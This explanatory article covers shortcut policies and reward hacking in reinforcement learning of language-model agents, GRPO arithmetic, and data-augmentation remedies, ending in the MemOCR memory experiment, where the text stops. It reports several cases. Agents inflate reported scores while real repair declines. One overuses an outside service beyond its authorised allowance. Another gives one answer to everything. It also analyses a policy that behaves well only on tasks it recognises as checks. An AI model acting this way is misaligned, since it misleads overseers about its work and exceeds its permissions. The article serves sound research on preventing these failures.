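# Shortcut policies in reinforcement learning with language-model agents, and how data augmentation constrains them

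## Background: language-model agents, reinforcement learning and shortcuts

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now use it to train language models as agents, which act over several steps by searching, reading, writing notes or running code. Because the score usually depends on the result rather than the method, an agent can settle on a shortcut policy, a strategy that earns high reward on the training tasks without the behaviour the designers wanted those tasks to teach. In *MemOCR*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a shortcut in which an agent that keeps notes can write everything in the same medium-sized style and never decide what matters. They use a common remedy, data augmentation, adding altered or newly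 built tasks to the training data so that the shortcut earns less reward.

### From predicting text to earning reward

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order of training for a language model. The model first learns to predict text by continuing documents from the web, then learns to imitate demonstrations that people have written. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which needs only a reward function, not demonstrations. At this stage we can treat the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation.

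Early reinforcement learning for language models treated a whole response to a prompt as a single action and gave it one score. An agent instead takes many steps, observing only part of its environment's state, and its actions include tool calls that change what it observes next. Reward may come for partial progress or only at the end, and when it comes only at the end, it is hard to tell which steps contributed to it.

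Each training step draws tasks, samples one or more rollouts (complete attempts) for each task, uses a verifier to assign each rollout a reward, and updates the policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes training one of them, R1-Zero, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of 512 rollouts. For mathematics, a fixed rule checked the final answer, and for programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. A second reward covered format, mainly whether the model put its reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek deliberately did not reward the quality of the reasoning, on the hypothesis that human-defined patterns might limit exploration. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Leaving the reasoning unconstrained also leaves room for shortcuts, since any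 route to a correct final answer earns the same accuracy reward.

### How GRPO turns scores into an update

R1-Zero learned through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network of about the policy's size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares rollouts of the same task with one another. If the rewards in a group of $G$ rollouts have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a rollout $i$ that earns $r_i$ has the advantage

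$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines the standard deviation as the square root of the average squared distance from the group mean, with $G$ as the divisor. A positive advantage makes the rollout's actions more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable.

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one rollout succeeds, its advantage is +3.87. If all 16 earn the same reward, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the dependence on the standard deviation as a bias of the method, because tasks on which nearly all rollouts succeed, or nearly all fail, produce unusually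 large advantages.

When reward arrives only at the end of a rollout, every token (a word or a piece of one) in that rollout receives the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a pointless web search in the middle of a successful rollout as strongly as the step that solved the problem.

Two further terms restrain the update. The first, clipping, uses the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. Once that ratio has passed a set limit in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the objective, which limits how much a single batch can change the policy. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, too tight a limit discards the learning signal from many tokens, while too loose a limit can make training unstable.

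The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence term is a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities drift from those of a reference policy, usually an earlier copy of the model. Its weight varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations set the weight to zero. Clipping limits how fast the policy changes, and the KL term limits how far it moves from the reference. Neither depends on why a rollout scored well, so neither distinguishes a shortcut from the intended policy, the behaviour that the designers wanted the reward to produce.

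### Shortcut policies, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

A shortcut policy can persist even when every answer is correct. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which suit a Python interpreter. In one run, they put a tag resembling a web-index label on every factual question. The tag did not indicate whether a search was necessary, but in training it appeared only on questions where searching helped. When they then put the same tag on school-level mathematics problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without the tag.

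Accuracy on those problems was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so checking only final answers would have revealed almost nothing. A different cue, an instruction to put the answer between tags, raised searches by only 9.5 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%.

Code-like tags on the mathematics problems produced no comparable misuse of Python. Yang and colleagues link this to competence, since the agent improved quickly on the factual questions and hardly at all on the mathematics. The meaning of the tag also mattered, as code-like tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. With only two tools and two kinds of question, the evidence for the link to competence is suggestive at best, but the link fits how GRPO works, since GRPO can reinforce a habit only through rollouts that score above their group's average.

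Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in how success is measured. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of it. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the measure that training actually uses, and call the pair hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

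where $J$ is the expected total reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0, although the owner values it at 1 against 2. If the proxy counts attic and bedroom, no such reversal exists. The condition is a demanding one: over the set of all policies that may act at random, a proxy and a true reward escape it only if one of them is constant.

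In goal misgeneralisation, the measure is right, but an agent can do well on the training tasks by pursuing either of two goals, and it pursues the wrong one when the situation changes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this in a video game where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Under their formal definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy earns low reward in the new environment and its behaviour there is more like that of an agent optimising some reward than that of an unoptimised device. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition does not formally specify what counts as low reward.

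In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the requirement that the system could have pursued the intended goal in the new situation, and drop the restriction to reinforcement learning. In one example, they showed the language model Gopher ten worked sums, each with exactly two unknown quantities that the model had to ask for. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked for the value of 6. The ten worked sums fit the rules "ask for what is missing" and "ask something before answering" equally well.

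The three ideas overlap because "shortcut policy" describes how a strategy relates to its training tasks, "reward hacking" refers to a fault in the measure, and "goal misgeneralisation" describes what happens after the tasks change. A useful test is whether a perfect measure of the intended result, applied to the same training tasks, would expose the strategy. It would expose the robot that cleans only the attic, but not the agent that searches whenever it sees a tag, because on the training questions the searches were useful and the answers right. A shortcut of that second kind turns into goal misgeneralisation if, in later tasks, the cue appears when the action isn't needed or is missing when it is. If that never happens, the shortcut may stay harmless.

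Some shortcuts are hard to classify. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) uses "shortcut" for any way of seeking reward that bypasses a task's stated requirements, and trains a small language model on two kinds. In a software-repair task, the reward was based on reports, and the reported score approached its maximum while actual repair declined. This is reward hacking by any definition. In a computing task, the reward accurately measured finished work, and the agent finished more by using an outside service beyond its authorised allowance. Whether that measure is flawed depends on whether "success" includes staying within the allowance. Even when only a quarter of the tasks rewarded overuse, violations that earned more reward than any permitted strategy reached 97.9% after 128 updates.

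Researchers also define reward hacking and specification gaming differently. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat the two as the same thing. They include both flawed rewards and environments with loopholes, and find only a fuzzy boundary between them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for what happens during training and "specification gaming" for the exploitation of flawed instructions in deployment.

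### Shortcut learning before and after reinforcement learning

The idea of shortcut learning is older than language-model agents. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped various failures under that name. Most came from supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of inputs with correct labels. Image classifiers recognised cows by the grass around them and failed when a cow stood on a beach. A pneumonia detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and did well because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others.

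Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by position, and its accuracy fell to chance once they could appear elsewhere. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separated the training pictures, so the data did not identify shape as the intended rule. More data of the same kind would not have helped, and a test set drawn in the same way could not have revealed the problem.

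Reinforcement learning adds a feedback loop because the policy affects its own training data. In supervised learning, the share of cows pictured on grass in the training set stays the same whatever the classifier does. *DeepSeekMath* notes that supervised fine-tuning takes both questions and answers from a fixed dataset, while GRPO takes only the questions from one and uses the current policy to generate the answers. As a shortcut becomes more probable, it appears in more of the rollouts, leaving fewer alternatives to compare it with.

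Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward by chopping trees in simulated worlds where trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned it more reward. As it became more skilled, it cleared the trees from most of the worlds, and chopping faster was no longer the right strategy. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing.

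### Three forms of data augmentation

Researchers also changed training data to block known shortcuts before language-model agents existed, and Geirhos and colleagues cite this as effective against image classifiers' reliance on texture. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines augmentation narrowly, as generating synthetic training data from existing data without collecting more. Researchers working on language-model agents use the term more loosely, and three forms of augmentation are relevant to shortcuts.

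One form of data augmentation alters the input on the assumption that the correct behaviour stays the same, which Ma and colleagues call optimality invariance. For a driving agent that learns from camera images, a designer can change the colour of the car or the style of the buildings without changing the correct steering. This breaks the link between an irrelevant feature and reward. For the agent that searched when it saw a tag, the designer would add the tag to some of the mathematics problems and remove it from some of the factual questions. The assumption can fail, for example if the designer recolours a traffic light, because that changes what the driver should do.

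A second form of data augmentation adds tasks on which the correct behaviour is different, to make the shortcut fail outright. A designer might remove a necessary fact from a question, so that the right response is to decline to answer, or shrink an agent's memory until only its most prominent notes remain legible. This takes more knowledge than altering inputs, because someone has to work out what the intended policy would do on the new task and supply a reward for it.

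The third form leaves the agent's tasks unchanged and adds training examples for the verifier. This is possible when the verifier is itself a learned model, and such models have shortcuts of their own. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, verbosity and markers of confidence among the surface features that reward models learn to reward, and warns that training a policy against such a model can amplify the bias into reward hacking. *DeepSeekMath* describes one version of the remedy, in which the developers score fresh samples from the current policy and keep training the reward model on them, mixed with 10% of older data. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek assembled 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers to train a reward model, and kept the better and worse answers comparable in length so that length alone could not predict which was preferred. A verifier that is a fixed rule has no training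 examples, so its designers have to rewrite the rule instead.

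## Why training by reward settles on a shortcut, and what an added task changes

### One group of eight rollouts

Suppose a policy attempts one task eight times. Six rollouts take a shortcut, and all six earn a reward of 1. The other two try the intended behaviour, which is harder to carry out, so one succeeds and earns 1 while the other fails and earns 0. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.331. GRPO then assigns these advantages:

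$$\frac{1 - 0.875}{0.331} \approx +0.38 \quad \text{(rewarded)}, \qquad \frac{0 - 0.875}{0.331} \approx -2.65 \quad \text{(failed)}$$

The six shortcut rollouts have a total advantage of +2.27. The two intended rollouts, one a success and one a failure, have a total of −2.27, because the success's positive advantage is only a seventh the size of the failure's negative one. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such totals change a policy's probabilities when it chooses among a fixed set of answers. The push on each answer's score is the total advantage of the rollouts that gave it, divided by the group size. Applied to a choice between two strategies, the same algebra gives a push of about +0.28 for the shortcut and −0.28 for the intended behaviour, so the intended behaviour becomes rarer.

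Even if both intended attempts had succeeded, all eight rewards would have been equal, and the group would have favoured neither behaviour. When a shortcut always earns the reward, training against it can leave the intended behaviour as likely as before or make it less likely, but can't make it more likely.

As the policy takes the shortcut more often, more groups contain only shortcut rollouts. If all eight rollouts in a group take the shortcut and earn the reward, every advantage is zero, so the reward doesn't push the policy away from it. Ye and colleagues prove a version of this for policies that have come to give a single answer. Such a policy stops changing, and if it occasionally tries a different answer that earns nothing, the negative advantage pushes it back toward its usual one. Their proof leaves out the KL term, but that term can help the policy leave the shortcut only if its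 weight isn't zero and the reference model already showed the intended behaviour.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested what happens when rewards don't vary. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result. The researchers trained only on a set of 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the KL term dominated the update.

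In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw a related decline in agents that act over several turns. They trained small language models on simple games and a simulated web shop. In one game, the spread of rewards within groups dropped sharply around step 40, while performance was still close to optimal, and the average reward collapsed around step 90. In another, the agents began to repeat fixed phrases instead of varying their reasoning. The agents were instructed to reason before each action, but they often went back to choosing actions directly when reasoning earned no extra reward. A drop in the spread of rewards does not always mean that training is failing, however, because the spread also drops when an agent has mastered the task.

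Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by training only on the starting positions where rewards varied most. With Proximal Policy Optimization, keeping 75% of the rollouts extended stable training in the first of those games from 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% avoided the collapse. This kind of filter relies on existing differences in reward, so if every rollout takes the same successful shortcut, it discards the group and leaves the shortcut unchanged.

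### How a rare shortcut takes over

Training can settle on a shortcut that is rare at the start. If one rollout in eight earns the reward, its advantage is +2.65, whether it solved the problem or guessed. In one experiment, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a single geometry problem that it rarely got right. A proper solution uses a pair of parallel lines and a marked angle of 130°. Some rollouts gave the correct answer, 40, with no working, and the verifier rewarded them.

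Average response length fell from 511 tokens to 46 within 58 training steps, with most of the drop in the first 20. Accuracy on other problems also fell, from 65.0% to 48.4% on the MATH-500 test and from 39.8% to 25.3% on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. The model had learned to skip its reasoning rather than to reason more efficiently, and it did so even on problems where it needed the reasoning.

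The researchers repeated the exercise with thirty problems, one per training run. Ten were hard, meaning the model had failed all of its first eight attempts. Three of these never earned a reward, and training on them barely changed the model. The other seven reached an average reward of at least 0.98, but this was weak evidence of what the model had learned. Four of the seven runs ended above the untrained model's 64.0% on MATH-500, the best at 71.4%, and three ended below it, the worst at 48.0%. All twenty runs on easier problems ended above 64.0%. Ten problems per level is a small sample, but the pattern fits the arithmetic of GRPO, in which a few lucky rollouts determine what is reinforced when proper solutions are rare.

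Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on 7,500 competition problems, without an answer key. The policy answered each problem eight times, and a rollout earned its reward by agreeing with the most common answer. The policy ended up answering "1" to almost every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1. In one case, a model trained by majority vote correctly calculated that a sum was −5/3 and then gave its answer as 1.

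Ye and colleagues attribute this to two features of the training. The policy uses the same parameters for every problem, so raising the score of "1" on one problem raises it on all of them, which makes "1" more likely to be the majority answer in the next vote. The KL penalty adds up over tokens, so changing a few answer tokens incurs a much smaller penalty than changing a whole chain of reasoning. Using a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, delayed the damage but did not prevent it. Its accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%.

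The remedy, outcome-masked GRPO, still computes the reward from the answers but uses it to reinforce only the reasoning before them, so the reward doesn't directly change the probabilities of the answer tokens. Together with two refinements to the reward, this brought the smaller model's average over nine benchmarks to 35.2%, compared with 32.6% for the best majority-vote checkpoint and 35.6% for training with correct answers. Without the mask, the collapse returned. A partial mask worked only if it was strong. Training stayed stable when answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, degraded slowly at half and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

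Masking works here without adding tasks because the designers know exactly which tokens carry the shortcut. When an agent searches the web every time it sees a certain tag, there are no tokens the designers can simply mask, because the same search tokens are correct on other tasks.

### How large a share of added tasks is enough

The alternative is to change which strategy earns more. If the same eight rollouts are run on a task where the shortcut earns nothing, the six shortcut rollouts fail and one of the two intended attempts succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125, the success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. The totals are the same size as before, with the signs reversed: +2.27 for the intended behaviour and −2.27 for the shortcut. A distinguishing task is one on which the shortcut earns less than the intended policy.

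Training on both kinds of task sets these pushes against each other. Let the shortcut lead the intended policy by an average reward of $g$ on the original tasks and trail it by $h$ on the added ones, and let $\lambda$ be the mixing ratio, the share of training tasks that are added ones. The intended policy earns more overall when

$$\lambda h > (1 - \lambda)\, g, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad \lambda > \frac{g}{g + h}$$

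Suppose the shortcut earns 0.80 on the original tasks against 0.75 for the intended policy, and 0.10 on the added tasks against 0.60. Then $g$ is 0.05, $h$ is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. A small share of added tasks is enough because the shortcut's advantage on the original tasks is only a tenth of its disadvantage on the added ones.

If the two strategies earn the same reward on the original tasks, $g$ is zero and any share of distinguishing tasks favours the intended policy, although a very small share may take effect slowly. This was roughly the case for the agent that searched whenever it saw a tag. If the shortcut does equally well on the added tasks, $h$ is zero and no share of them is enough to favour the intended policy.

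Both gaps change during training because they depend on how well the policy can carry out the intended behaviour. Early on, that behaviour might earn only 0.40 on the original tasks and 0.20 on the added ones, while the shortcut still earns 0.80 and 0.10. Then $g$ is 0.40, $h$ is 0.10 and the threshold is 80%. A mixture that would steer a skilled policy away from the shortcut can therefore push an unskilled one towards it, and the policy may stop practising the intended behaviour before it becomes skilled enough to earn more that way. Designers can first teach the intended behaviour from demonstrations, or make the early added tasks easier. They rarely know $g$ and $h$ in advance, so they usually have to find a workable share of added tasks by experiment, as researchers have done with unanswerable questions.

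GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which favours tasks with less varied rewards, also shifts the threshold. For large groups, with typical standard deviations $\sigma_o$ on original tasks and $\sigma_a$ on added ones, the condition becomes

$$\lambda > \frac{g/\sigma_o}{g/\sigma_o + h/\sigma_a}$$

In the 9% example, if half of all rollouts take the shortcut, the average success rates are 0.775 on original tasks and 0.35 on added ones, with standard deviations of 0.418 and 0.477, and the threshold rises to 10.2%. If 95% of rollouts take the shortcut, success on the added tasks is rarer, its standard deviation is smaller, and the threshold falls to 7.6%. With groups of eight, the thresholds are closer to 9%, at 9.7% and 8.5%, because a group with at least one success and one failure can't have a standard deviation below 0.33. Normalisation affects the threshold much less than the policy's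 skill does.

### When the policy can recognise the added tasks

The threshold comes from comparing two policies that each behave the same way on every task. A policy that can tell the two kinds of task apart can earn more by taking the shortcut on the original tasks, which earns 0.80, and behaving as intended on the added ones, which earns 0.60. The table gives the average reward of each policy in the example.

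| Share of added tasks | Always the shortcut | Always as intended | As intended only on added tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.765 | 0.743 | 0.790 |
| 20% | 0.660 | 0.720 | 0.760 |
| 50% | 0.450 | 0.675 | 0.700 |

The policy in the last column earns the most reward at every share. If it can perfectly tell the added tasks from the original ones, adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't help, because the shortcut still earns 0.05 more on the original tasks. The designers would see good results on the added tasks and might conclude that the shortcut was gone.

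Recognition is seldom perfect, and mistakes are expensive, since taking the shortcut on an added task loses 0.50 while behaving as intended on an original task loses only 0.05. If the policy classifies both kinds of task correctly with probability $d$, telling them apart beats always behaving as intended when

$$d > \frac{\lambda h}{(1 - \lambda)\, g + \lambda h}$$

At a 20% share, telling the tasks apart earns the policy more reward once it is right about 71% of the time, and at a 50% share it has to be right about 91% of the time. A larger share therefore helps when recognition is imperfect, but making the tasks harder to tell apart is more direct. If every added question comes from one template, is unusually short or mentions an unusual file, the policy has an easy cue. Yang and colleagues' tag experiment showed that language-model agents pick up such cues. Designers can copy the wording,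 length and sources of the original tasks and change only the feature that decides which behaviour is right. They can also test the policy on tasks that distinguish the shortcut from the intended behaviour but are built differently from those in training.

### When the policy never tries the intended behaviour

An added task can penalise the shortcut only if another rollout on the same task earns a higher reward. If all eight rollouts take the shortcut and fail, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the shortcut is not penalised. $h$ may be large, but the policy has no sample from which to learn it.

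Suppose the policy tries the intended behaviour in 1% of rollouts and succeeds in 60% of those attempts. A group of eight rollouts then contains at least one success about 4.7% of the time, so roughly 19 groups in 20 provide no learning signal. If the policy tries the behaviour in only 0.1% of rollouts, about one group in 200 contains a success. When a success does occur, it gets a large advantage, which partly makes up for its rarity.

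The three hard problems that never earned a reward are an example of this, but a problem that earns no reward at first can earn one later. Ye and colleagues followed 3,795 problems on which all eight of a model's first attempts had failed. By the end of training, the model had solved about 65% of them at least once, because what it learned on other problems carried over. Added tasks can benefit in the same way if they use skills the policy practises elsewhere, but they benefit less when the missing behaviour, such as declining to answer, occurs nowhere else in training.

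Another approach is to rewrite the tasks so that some attempts succeed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* did this by swapping a problem's answer with one of its given numbers. One original problem gave the number 2 and had the answer 9/2, so the rewritten version gave 9/2 and asked for the 2. A problem with several numbers yielded several such versions. After training on the rewritten set, the model averaged 36.9% over five benchmarks, against 31.9% after training on the original hard problems and 30.9% with no training. The paper is inconsistent about the 31.9%, since elsewhere its scores for training on the original hard problems are identical to the untrained model's. In either case, training on the rewritten set gives a higher average.

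### When a different shortcut satisfies both kinds of task

Distinguishing tasks rule out only the strategies that fail on them. In the running example, suppose another shortcut earns 0.78 on the original tasks and 0.58 on the added ones. When the added tasks make up 20% of the mixture, this shortcut earns 0.74 overall, more than the intended policy's 0.72, even though the old shortcut now earns less than the intended policy. An agent that writes notes could similarly find one fixed layout that works for every task in its training mixture, without ever deciding what matters.

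Changes to the reward can also replace one failure with another. Besides majority voting, Ye and colleagues tested a method that rewards a model's confidence in its own output, and over ten passes through the data the model came to repeat itself confidently. In a writing task, rewarding certainty about the answer alone led the model to submit three dots for nearly every prompt. Ye and colleagues also tried using separate models to score the reasoning without an answer key. With one of these scoring models, the policy's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 2.2%, and with two others it fell to zero, all within about 40 steps. These experiments changed the reward rather than adding tasks, so they show only that removing one route to reward can leave others open.

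Designers can make shortcuts less likely by adding tasks that differ from the original in several unrelated ways, which leaves fewer shortcuts that work on every task. They can also read rollouts after each change to check for new shortcuts, then build tasks on which those fail. Neither method guarantees that the agent will learn the intended strategy next.

### Altering only the input

The easiest task to add changes only the input and reuses the old reward. This is valid only under optimality invariance. Ma and colleagues define this formally as the condition that, for every observation $o$ and alteration $\tau$, the expected future reward of each action is the same for $\tau(o)$ as for $o$, and so is the policy. Cropping the edges of a picture usually meets the condition when a robot stands in the middle. Rotating or flipping the picture may not, unless the designer also adjusts the actions.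 For a language-model agent, shuffling a set of retrieved documents is harmless unless the question is about the first one.

Even a valid alteration can distort the update if the designer makes it at the wrong point. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the common practice of collecting rollouts on ordinary images and altering the stored images before the update. In Proximal Policy Optimization, the probability ratio that clipping limits also weights each action in the update. With altered images it becomes

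$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid f(s))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

where $s$ is the original input, $f(s)$ the altered one and $a$ the action. Before any update, the new and old policies are identical and the ratio should be 1. Here it need not be, because nothing makes the policy treat $s$ and $f(s)$ alike.

Suppose the policy chose an action with probability 0.1 on the original image but would choose it with probability 0.7 on the altered one. The ratio of the two probabilities then starts at 7. If the action turned out well, the ratio is already above the clipping limit, so the policy learns nothing from the action. If it turned out badly, clipping doesn't apply and the penalty is multiplied by seven. The estimate no longer measures how well the policy does on the inputs where it acted.

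Raileanu and colleagues avoid this in an algorithm called data-regularized actor-critic, or DrAC. It computes the usual objective $J_{\text{PPO}}$ on the original images only, and uses the altered images in two penalties:

$$J = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha \left( \text{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid f(s))\big] + \big(V(s) - V(f(s))\big)^2 \right)$$

One penalty grows when the policy's action probabilities differ between the two versions of an image. The other grows when the value network, which estimates future reward, assigns the two versions different values $V$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much these penalties count. The method remains in use, and *Adaptive Data Exploitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates both penalties.

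The test was Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels drawn from the full range. With the best alteration for each game, agents trained with the penalties averaged 138% of the test score of an agent trained without alterations, compared with 131% for agents trained by altering the stored images directly. This 7-point gap is modest, given a reported spread of around 10 points. The difference was much clearer on three games when the alterations were grayscale and random colour filters. Altering the images directly then did considerably worse than leaving them unaltered, while the version with penalties matched or beat the unaltered baseline.

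Raileanu and colleagues also measured how much the agents relied on the background, by changing it and comparing the action probabilities before and after. The difference was 0.25 for the ordinary agent, 0.19 with direct alteration and 0.16 with the penalties and an automatic choice of alteration, so all three still relied on the background to some extent. The choice of alteration also mattered, since picking one at random for each update gave an average test score of 103%, hardly better than using no alteration.

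GRPO has no value network, so only the first penalty would carry over. A simpler solution in language-model training is to alter the prompt before sampling, so that the policy generates new rollouts for the altered task. Both probabilities in the ratio then refer to the same input, which removes the problem, though it requires generating more text. In the tag example, the agent would attempt the newly tagged problems instead of learning from old attempts with the tag pasted in.

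Corrado and Hanna (2023), in *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates*, studied a case where reusing altered records makes sense. They alter a whole step, including the action, the reward and the next state, and require that the altered step could really happen in the environment. This excludes, for example, a recoloured image that the environment would never produce. Because the current policy might never have taken the altered steps, they use algorithms that can learn from data produced by other policies. In simulated robot-arm tasks, they found that generating more altered steps, and so reusing each one less often, made learning considerably more efficient, and that some tasks were solvable only that way.

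All of these methods make a policy less sensitive to the feature that the designer varies, so they don't prevent a shortcut that never depended on that feature. CoReward, which Ye and colleagues compared with their own method, paraphrases each problem and uses the majority answer to one version as the label for the other. A policy that answers "1" to everything passes this check perfectly, because its answer stays the same when a problem is reworded. At its best checkpoint, CoReward averaged higher than plain majority voting on one of three models and slightly lower on the other two. In longer training it also broke down, but its outputs became uncertain and scattered rather than settling on one answer.

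## Uniform formatting in an agent's memory: the MemOCR experiment

An agent that works through a long document or many web pages soon has more text than a language model can take in at once, so it has to keep notes. Most such agents keep notes in plain text, where a background detail takes up as much room per word as the fact that answers the question. Shi and colleagues presented an alternative called MemOCR at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent writes a formatted page, and a program turns the page into a picture and shrinks it. Only large type stays legible, so the agent has to choose which facts to write large, but training on ordinary questions gives it little reason to choose well.

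### How the agent writes and reads its notes

A single model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts both text and images, writes and reads the notes. The source text arrives in chunks of 5,000 tokens. After each chunk, the model rewrites its notes in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold type and lists, using the new chunk, its previous notes and the question it will have to answer at the end. Its instructions are to put more important information in larger or bolder type.

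After the last chunk, a program that involves no language model converts the Markdown into a web page with a fixed style sheet and takes a screenshot. It then shrinks the screenshot to fit a budget of visual tokens, the units into which the model divides an image, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. A budget of 1,024 tokens allows about 803,000 pixels, while a budget of 16 allows 12,544, or a picture of 112 by 112. The model answers from the picture and the question, without the source text or the Markdown.

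### Why a uniform page works at a large budget

Text of length $L$ at scale $s$ covers an area roughly proportional to $L s^2$, and its cost in visual tokens grows with the area. Doubling the type size of a phrase quadruples its cost. Suppose a page consists of passages with lengths $L_j$ and scales $s_j$, and the program shrinks it to $P$ pixels. Each character in passage $i$ then gets about

$$\frac{P\, s_i^2}{\sum_j L_j s_j^2}$$

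pixels. If every passage has the same scale, $s$ cancels and each character gets $P$ divided by the total length. Writing everything larger gains nothing, because the program has to shrink the larger page further. Only differences in size within the page matter.

Suppose an agent's notes contain 1,000 characters, and the answer depends on 30 of them. One page shows all the characters at the same size, and the other puts those 30 in a heading four times as large as the rest. The table gives the width in pixels of the square that each character would fill, ignoring margins and line spacing.

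| Budget | Uniform page | Heading on the other page | Rest of the other page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 20 | 67 | 17 |
| 32 tokens | 5 | 17 | 4 |
| 16 tokens | 3.5 | 12 | 3 |

At 512 tokens, the model can read either page and answer correctly. The uniform page is slightly better when the agent is unsure which facts matter, because enlarging the wrong 30 characters makes the right ones a little smaller. At 32 tokens, the uniform page is too blurred to read, while the heading on the other page is still as large as the ordinary text was at 512.

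Shi and colleagues set out to prevent a shortcut in which the agent formats its memory page uniformly. If training uses only a generous budget, a uniform page earns about as much reward as one that ranks its evidence. The mixing threshold is therefore low, and even a modest weight on a task where uniform pages fail should favour ranking.

### Three tasks for each set of notes

The training questions come from HotpotQA, a dataset where most answers require facts from more than one document. Shi and colleagues added unrelated documents until each source text reached about 30,000 tokens, or six chunks. The agent then used each finished set of notes for three tasks.

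| Task | Question | Budget | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | 512 tokens | 1.0 |
| Shrunken memory | Original | 32 tokens | 0.7 |
| Detail question | New, about a minor fact in the notes | 512 tokens | 0.3 |

The shrunken-memory task, which is the distinguishing task, divides both the height and the width of the picture by four, leaving a sixteenth of the pixels. On its own, it would encourage a different shortcut, in which the agent writes its best guess at the answer in enormous type and neglects everything else. The detail question discourages this by testing information in the smaller type, at a budget where that type should be legible. Shi and colleagues left out the fourth combination, a detail question about a shrunken picture, because they considered it infeasible to read fine details under such compression.

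The detail question is always about something in the finished notes, so it never tests for a fact that the agent left out. It can penalise details that are too small to read, but it gives the agent no direct reason to include them.

### One score for the writing, three for the reading

Each set of notes leads to three answers, one per task, and each answer gets its own GRPO advantage. Shi and colleagues keep these advantages separate for the reading stage. If they were averaged, a correct answer from a clear picture could become less likely because the model had misread a blurred picture of the same notes.

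The writing stage is different, since one page has to serve all three tasks. Its advantage is therefore the weighted average

$$A = \frac{\sum_k w_k A^{(k)}}{\sum_k w_k}$$

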